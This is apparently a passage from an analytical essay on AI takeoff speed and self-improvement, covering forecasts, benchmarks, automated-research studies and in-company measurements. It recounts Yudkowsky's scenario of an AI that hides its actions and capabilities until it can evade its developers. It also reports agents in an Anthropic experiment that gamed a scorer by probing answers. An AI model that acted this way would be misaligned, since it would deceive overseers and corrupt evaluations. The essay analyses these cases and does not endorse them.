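The survey supports Christiano's view that progress is steadiest in whatever developers are trying to improve. AI Impacts separated side features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its main job. The sixteen trends in side features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including two large ones. The six trends in main performance had two jumps in total, neither of them large. Six trends is a small sample, but the result is relevant to AI because AI companies care about how well their products work.

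Grace also observes that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in fifteen of the 38 trends, and that in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI progress would also be evidence of acceleration, so people who see one should not expect progress to return to its old pace.

### Christiano's forecast about the world economy

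Christiano turned the gradual view into a forecast that events could prove wrong. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing slightly less than 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19 percent a year.

Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of any invention usually comes first because it is easier to build. A slightly worse version of world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception in the historical record. He was less sure of his forecast than his reputation suggests, and gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

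In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage. He agreed that there is always some earlier version, but denied that it has to matter. He argued that an hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these did not fly at a fifth of the speed of their successful plane. He asked which company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much, and which currency came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

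The business examples are weaker evidence of sudden jumps than the reactor. Amazon's competitors may have been nearly as good at selling books and still have lost, because customers go to the best shop. This suggests that a small lead can be worth a lot, which is relevant to concentration, but not that ability itself increases in jumps.

Yudkowsky also described how events could turn suddenly even if AI ability grows smoothly. An AI that wants to act against its developers but can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has reason to wait, because they would probably catch it. Once it can hide everything, it has reason to act. Its behaviour then changes at once, though its ability to hide may have risen steadily. The change would not show up in any trend line beforehand, particularly if the AI also concealed how capable it was. This argument is about control and does not depend on a jump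 in ability, but it does depend on an AI with hostile plans passing every test its developers set.

Yudkowsky argued last that economic output is a poor gauge of AI's abilities. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time before its release, so an AI that could design one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. He expected the economy to keep growing by about 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone, with no period of extraordinary growth first.

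By late 2026 neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had clearly been proved right. Weaker systems did come first, as Christiano expected, and people have had years to study, sell and regulate them. But there is no sign yet of a four-year doubling of world output, and Yudkowsky also predicted ordinary growth in the years before a catastrophe. The dispute is hard to settle partly because Christiano's forecast depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI, and technologies tend to spread slowly. If AI went smoothly from useful to overwhelming in eighteen months, the forecast would fail even though there had been no sudden jump.

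Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, now takes that possibility seriously. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November, reports his view that, unless developers slow down, there is one chance in three of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. If such a system appeared by November 2027, and the economy had grown at 3 percent a year for the first three of the four years before that, it would have to grow by about 83 percent in the fourth to double in time. So in that third of cases, the four-year doubling he described in 2018 as a middle stage would almost certainly not come before superintelligence, although it could still come before a one-year doubling if the economy took time to respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano sees a 50 percent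 chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, and wants them to pause work on better algorithms until their security and safety methods are ready.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

AI researchers had a similar argument about smooth and sudden change. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. A standard example was arithmetic, where small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple sums and versions with about 13 billion parameters or more did far better. To people who expected a critical threshold, such jumps looked like a series of smaller thresholds.

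Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Most of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. A model that gets each symbol of a ten-symbol answer right half of the time gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts. If its accuracy per symbol rises to 80, 90 and then 99 percent, it gives a perfect answer 11, 35 and then 90 percent of the time. A model that improves steadily on each symbol will seem to learn the task rather suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's progress in arithmetic looked smooth. In a large collection of tests, they found that over 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced apparent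 emergent abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing such a rule.

This resolved much of the forecasting problem, because a researcher who tracks the measure that improves smoothly can often predict the jump. The jumps are still real, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a bank can't use software that gets only nine out of ten digits right.

Elo chess ratings show the same thing without any neural networks. The table follows an imaginary program that gains 100 points a year against a champion whose rating stays the same, assuming no draws. The last column gives the program's chance of winning more than half the games in a hundred-game match.

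| Year | Program's rating against the champion's | Games won | Chance of winning the match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −400 | 9% | almost 0% |
| 2 | −200 | 24% | almost 0% |
| 3 | −100 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 4 | equal | 50% | 46% |
| 5 | +100 | 64% | 99.7% |
| 6 | +200 | 76% | almost 100% |

All three columns describe the same program. Its rating rises in a straight line and its share of games won rises in a gentle curve, but its chance of winning the match goes from almost zero to almost certain in two years. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point by imagining an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 gets it a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

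Whether AI "jumps" therefore depends on the measure. In general this doesn't help either side much, because a critic can nearly always find a smooth measure afterwards and a proponent can nearly always find a sharp one. For the threshold claim, the relevant measures are the ones that decide outcomes, such as whether a company still needs human researchers or whether an attacker gets past a defence. Those are contests and all-or-nothing tasks, so they are more like the last column than the first. People can still use the smooth measures to estimate roughly when the last column will change.

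### Current trends and Naam's case against an explosion

The best-known smooth measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI systems complete half of the time. METR first found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled about every three months, which raises yearly growth from a bit more than threefold to sixteenfold, but no single model has been far above the trend line.

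Costs have fallen just as fast. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year. The cost per question of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later, a 750-fold drop.

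The shorter doubling time is evidence of acceleration, though not necessarily of AI improving itself. Companies were spending far more over the same years, and in 2024 they began to train models to reason at length before answering. The measure also exaggerates progress when systems already make few mistakes. If a system has a 1 percent chance at every step of making a mistake that ruins the task, it has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. Halving the chance of a mistake to 0.5 percent doubles the number of steps, and as Ord points out, reducing it to zero makes the number infinite.

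Grace's survey includes the size of British warships, which grew faster and faster until, around 1860, extending the curve gave arbitrarily large ships within the decade. In 1858 Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve. Its owners never filled its holds, and by many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. An accelerating trend can run into a limit that the curve doesn't include, in this case a lack of customers.

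Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about fast progress, believes that AI is nowhere near an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. He fits curves to the available data to estimate how much each gain contributes to the next, and concludes that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks returns are diminishing sharply despite the impressive numbers, since companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace and may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but not an explosion. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

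Naam estimates that the present loop has a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 would make it self-sustaining. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the returns to AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, although the two models differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The choice of axes could explain much of the gap.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in research effort raises a model's score on some index by 10 points. On a chart of scores, returns diminish severely, since the second 10 points take ten times as much effort as the first. Now suppose that every 10 points also make the longest task the model can complete ten times as long. On a chart of task lengths, the same data show no diminishing returns, because ten times the effort always brings ten times the length. Both charts are correct, but the strength of the loop depends on how much more research a model does when it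 scores 10 points higher, and neither chart measures that. So a fitted curve can give Naam's answer or the opposite one, depending on which measure is plotted. The same objection applies to people who predict an explosion by extrapolating the time horizon.

Naam's later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), has less of this problem because it compares one measure of task length with another. It sets the forecasts against figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. One popular method estimates METR's time horizon from Epoch's general index of AI capability. For the best models on 1 September, it gives 26.7 hours at a success rate of 80 percent. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about twelve and nine minutes. Part of that gap comes from comparing different models,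 but by his calculation the estimates are still 33 and 41 times too high for the same models. Naam blames the benchmarks, which use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong and so leave out the messiness of ordinary work.

That is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of what AI can do in a real job. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because a low starting level can still rise quickly. Naam does report that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, but four months is a short record. His critics object that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible for anyone.

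Other forecasters revised their forecasts in the opposite direction that same autumn. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace its entire human research staff with AI, unless someone deliberately slows progress. In August, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They disagree with Naam mainly about which company's evidence to trust, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling part of its report.

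### Famous conjectures as a test

Mathematics offers a test of AI progress that depends less on anyone's index. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, an old problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to check but unlikely to have been found by brute force.

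Then, in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, until Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

In half a year, AI went from solving a well-known problem in geometry to solving perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The underlying ability may still have grown smoothly. A list of solved conjectures can make gradual progress look like a leap because each conjecture is either proved or not, the same all-or-nothing scoring used in the arithmetic tests.

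Critics of the threshold can point out that AI became superhuman in mathematics, one of the most prestigious intellectual fields, and no general takeover followed. Governments, armies and companies still work much as they did the year before. Naam begins his argument by saying that "narrow superintelligence" already exists but has not led to an intelligence explosion. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so success there is weak evidence of how AI will do in fields where checking is slow. All this counts against the idea of a single level of intelligence at which everything changes together.

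A year of astonishing mathematics by AI without a takeover counts for much less against Yudkowsky. He never claimed that proving theorems would give an AI power over the world, and he expected striking successes in narrow fields with little effect on daily life. His example in 2021 was AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to start replacing other methods while vaccines still waited for officials to approve them. His view and Christiano's both allow for such a year, so it hardly helps to decide between them. Proponents can fairly add that the results refute more confident sceptics, who thought such systems could only rearrange what people had already written. Skill in mathematics is also closer to skill in AI research than most other human skills are.

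A more informative test would be a period in which AI did nearly all AI research and progress still failed to speed up. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the argument deserves so much attention. He wrote in his introduction that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will look godlike by 2040 whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. By November, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) was even more sceptical that people worried about safety should be discussing an explosion at all.

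### A new kind of AI

Every trend so far describes the kind of AI that companies build today. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the human brain, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that the danger comes from a different kind, which has yet to be invented. He thinks the brain uses a fairly simple learning method that lets people work out entirely new fields for themselves, and that language models don't use this method and won't reach the same level. He expects someone to discover it sooner or later. Because the brain needs so little data and energy, he expects the new AI to need far less computing power than today's largest models, and to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with little further research. If he is right, trends in time horizons and benchmark costs don't track the kind of AI that poses the danger.

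The history of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, shows that a technology can improve suddenly. For decades the highest temperature at which a known superconductor worked rose by about 0.4 degrees a year, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin (about −243 °C). In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, an unexpected kind of superconductor, worked at around that limit. The following year a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, a jump that AI Impacts counts as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the earlier materials, but the first ceramic, though only modestly above the trend, alerted other researchers that something had changed.

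Christiano's argument applies here too, since a worse version of Byrnes's AI should come first and be useful. Byrnes can answer that companies might ignore this version while it lagged behind excellent language models, just as early planes were no use for crossing an ocean. That is plausible, but the better existing AI becomes, the smaller the leap when a newcomer overtakes it, and the faster rivals with millions of automated researchers could copy the discovery.

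The proofs of 2026 also weaken his premise that language models lack something essential to original discovery, although that lack would show least in a field where results can be checked perfectly. No present trend can confirm or exclude the possibility he raises. It matters in practice because regulators who monitor only the largest data centres could miss a project that needs only a small one.

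## Controlled tests of AI doing research

A self-improvement loop needs AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. In 2026 several groups tested this ability directly by giving AI systems real research problems and comparing the results with the work of human experts. Solved conjectures and the length of tasks that AI can complete are only indirect measures of it. The tests provide evidence about acceleration, but very little about jumps, concentration or control.

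The results depend heavily on whether a computer can check success. AI systems now match or beat experts on some research problems that come with a score, such as how fast a program runs or how well a small model predicts unseen text, but they have so far done badly on open-ended ones. On a scored problem, a researcher can try an idea, check the score and try again. Open-ended research has no such score, and researchers have to decide which hypotheses deserve attention, what evidence would settle the question, and when to abandon an approach and start over.

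### Choosing experiments

An earlier test, RE-Bench (2024), gave AI agents and human experts seven research-engineering problems with time limits. It could not separate good research decisions from good programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to isolate those decisions. AI researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it measures only skill at design and interpretation.

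Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no one can train a model on them, but they published an example task that is not one of the eight. In it, the researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to select half a billion for training a small model. The score depends on how well that model then predicts clean text in all nine languages.

The person or model under test describes an experiment in words, and an AI programmer, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. The programmer is not told whether its instructions come from a human or a model. Each attempt has 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field beforehand and barred them from using AI to design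 experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the human baseline.

The main measure is how efficiently a model uses chip time compared with the best expert. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, although it refused one of the eight tasks. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary.

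This bears on the argument that a shortage of experiments would hold back automated researchers. Getting the same result from half the chip time helps as much as doubling the speed of the chips. More thinking also seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

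The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. Ignoring chip time, it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. An invented example shows how the two trends are compatible. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 with every doubling of chip time and reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 in 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. A model that is always 0.3 ahead reaches it in 5 hours, so its multiplier is 8. After 40 hours, however, the two models score only 1.1 and 1.3. The three-month doubling therefore measures how much less chip time models need to reach results that experts can also reach, not how far models go beyond them. It is also based on less than a year of releases.

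TasteVal is also tidier than most research. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the score that researchers see predicts the final score well. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of hiding the score on four tasks. The multipliers fell by roughly half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the scores visible, which put the models at a disadvantage in this comparison. At the recent pace of improvement, halving the multiplier amounts to a delay of three or four months. Hiding the score did not slow the improvement from one model to the other, which was eightfold with the score and more than ninefold without it.

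Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature, and it found no new component in any of them. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. Sceptics can reasonably take this as a sign that models optimise and do not invent, but the experts' submissions contained no new components either, and forty hours of chip time may be too little for anyone to invent much. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

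When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the estimated chance that better taste alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that models improve at choosing problems, which TasteVal did not test, as fast as they improve at choosing experiments.

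They also applied the trend to the framework of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where it would make progress in algorithms self-sustaining under most plausible assumptions if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only under the more optimistic half of those assumptions. It would not be self-sustaining under any of them once experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget.

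### Nine copies of Claude on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes AI agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety with hardly any guidance. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

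Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their code and findings, and reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The comparison was uneven. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. They cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some found correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On maths problems, one agent ignored the weak teacher and always chose the most common answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

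A better test is whether the methods work on other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and that the coding score was about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, but they also say the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

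That failure matters for a self-improvement loop, which speeds up only if discoveries on small models improve the large ones that do the next round of research. In a more encouraging follow-up from August 2026, Anthropic set automated researchers to work on ten common failures of AI behaviour, such as deception. Their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, though that is a modest increase in size by the industry's standards.

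The April experiment also bears on whether many copies of one researcher are much more useful than one. Left to themselves, the nine agents soon settled on similar ideas, as the critic of the imaginary company of Avas would expect. They still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. Giving each agent a different, rather vague starting hint was enough to keep their ideas distinct, and it led to much better results.

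Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It argues that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible when a computer can score every attempt, but without a score, someone still has to decide which results are worth keeping.

### Papers graded by the people who knew the answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research that has no score to aim for. They took the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by editing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less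 accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, further money for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The papers got a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. In the project on alarms, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and found that they did not work. It then concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

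The agents' logs show how the projects went wrong. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas early, based on small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over.

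The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty machines by themselves, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own first ideas.

The same model, Opus 4.8, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal. It was nearly as efficient as the best experts on checkable research, where it had a defined problem and a score, but on open-ended research, where it had neither, it wrote papers far below the standard for publication.

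The study has no human comparison group, however. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and nobody asked other researchers to answer them in six days. So the study shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not that they did worse than people would have in the same time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample, though repeating the alarms project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues state that some of them are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near, and they released the reviews and other records so that readers can check their interpretation.

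*IdeaTaste* (2026), which has a much larger sample, compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six language models with the work that human researchers went on to publish in four areas of AI. The models reached only 18 percent of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI also rated the models' proposals lower, above all on their chance of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models were not finding promising directions that people had missed.

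This comparison favours people somewhat, because published ideas have usually survived some testing. The experts also judged how likely the proposals were to succeed, but nobody carried them out. Chan and colleagues cite other work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. A model may therefore be good at ranking ideas that people suggest but poor at producing its own.

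### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 65 percent of the marks on average and Claude Fable 5.2 earned 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI capability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

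The reports could average 82 percent without a single pass because a report can meet most of the requirements and still be unusable. The result shows that employees cannot yet hand over these tasks completely, but not how much time they would save by correcting a draft. Epoch also mostly studies AI trends rather than developing new models.

The pace of improvement is at least as striking as the remaining gap. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) recall in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI failed every task when a colleague tried to automate his own job in February. In their October round, the best models averaged 65 percent. If the two later rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about three weeks.

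Programming shows a similar gap between passing a test and doing the job. In March 2026 Whitfill and colleagues found that maintainers of software projects would reject many AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's automatic tests. Code can pass the tests and still be hard to read or fit badly with the rest of a program. So a benchmark score can overstate how much useful work AI does, even in a field where computers can check much of the work. But the finding concerns AI's ability at one time, and if benchmarks always overstated that ability to the same degree, the rate of improvement would be unchanged.

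### Whether the gap will last

Sceptics infer from such results that success on scored tasks will not lead to an intelligence explosion. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both worked on the study of the rejected papers, make this argument in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They predict rapid progress wherever a computer can measure success, for example in making existing systems more efficient. They don't expect this to produce broad self-improvement, because the slowest part of research would hold back the rest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks.

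There is good evidence that a chasm exists but very little that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would need to measure open-ended work at two or more times, and in November Kapoor and colleagues were still relying on the first round of rejected papers. Epoch's scores on real work have risen quickly. On TasteVal, the two models improved about as much with the score hidden as with it visible. However, hiding the score makes a task only mildly open-ended, since the models still knew exactly what problem they had to solve.

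Proponents reply that AI research is unusually easy to check. Chan and colleagues point out that it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and they expect AI to automate it before most other work. Even the sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan expect efficiency gains to come quickly, and in the standard model of self-improvement, a loop could in principle run a long way on those gains. In Tadepalli's model, however, efficiency alone is not enough, and open-ended work may well be among the tasks that would still need people.

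It is unknown how much open-ended research the loop requires, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far progress at the leading companies depends on it. A company might achieve a great deal by improving thousands of scored components. But a score on a small model can mislead, and a search that kept only what worked best at small scale might have rejected the transformer.

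The other reply is that gaps like this have closed quickly before. In 2023 AI could complete only AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, according to Chan and colleagues, and it now completes some that take hours or days. The agents that wrote the rejected papers handled engineering problems that most of the surveyed collaborators had expected them to fail at. This is a strong argument against treating the failures of mid-2026 as permanent. But many of the gaps that closed were in skills that computers can check, where developers can train a model by rewarding success. Progress on those skills may be a poor guide to progress on skills that computers can't check.

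Developers could extend the same training to open-ended research if they had an AI judge that reliably recognised good work. The evidence on whether AI can do this is mixed. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft of the two papers and raised many of the right objections, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The models in Epoch's test rated their own output above better human work, so they would make poor judges. Anthropic hopes that better methods for learning from weak teachers could help to train AI to evaluate "fuzzier" tasks. If that worked, a result on a scored problem would lead to progress on problems that are harder to score.

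The sceptics are right that AI could not do the whole job of an AI researcher in the 2026 tests, but they have not shown that this will still be true in a year or two. The proponents have shown very fast progress on an important part of the job, but they are extrapolating when they assume the rest will follow at the same speed.

The sceptics' case would be much stronger if Kirgis and colleagues repeated their study with twenty papers, using models that clearly outperform experts on TasteVal, and reviewers still rejected nearly all of the results. It would also be stronger if automated researchers kept finding methods that work on small models but fail on commercial ones. Another record on a scored benchmark would do little to settle the dispute, because both sides expect one.

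The proponents' case would gain most if agents did as well as human teams in a fair contest in open-ended research. Both sides would get the same questions, time and money, reviewers would not know who had written which paper, and the organisers would count every failed attempt. Such a result would remove the main evidence for a lasting gap. It would also help the proponents if AI judges improved enough to reliably pick the better of two papers. A more direct sign of a working loop would be a method that agents found on their own and that clearly improved the next commercial model.

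## Measurements and testimony from inside AI companies

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the effect should appear first inside the few companies that build the strongest models. These companies publish some figures on how they use AI in research, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic let outside evaluators study data it does not publish. Almost all of this evidence is about acceleration, though a little is about jumps, and some of the employees' fears are about control.

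### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes the most detail. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own count, AI's share of the code the company approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that its engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity, not quality.

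The METR researcher Thomas Kwa has considered what such a rise implies about bottlenecks. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then even instantaneous coding would let them finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means they now use far more code for each hour of other work. Some of that code may be worth little. One possibility raised in the discussion of Kwa's post is that companies test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

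Anthropic's other figures rose just as steeply. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody had audited any of these numbers, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

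The measurement most relevant to the dispute is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. According to Anthropic, this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The share at Level 5, the highest level on the company's automation scale, was still zero. The scale does not measure how much each task matters, so a quarter of the tasks may account for much less than a quarter of the progress.

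OpenAI and Google describe similar uses of AI but give no comparable numbers. OpenAI told the source cited by Chan and colleagues that practically every part of the company uses AI, and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google said it uses AI in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research-debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. In a September 2026 post, which Narayanan quotes, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". It added that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely, because people might lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understand. Anthropic also writes "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs its own successor.

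Staff surveys are the weakest of the companies' evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on one, and concluded that the survey provided little information, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes another survey, in which one of 18 Anthropic researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Todd doubts that the productivity gains were large enough to explain how good that model was.

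Anthropic also reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research examined this claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April. On a strict reading, the claim means that AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

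### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better approach is to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster than before. METR attempted this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

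METR's published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that the index has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives results from several versions of the calculation.

| How METR estimated it | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
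| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
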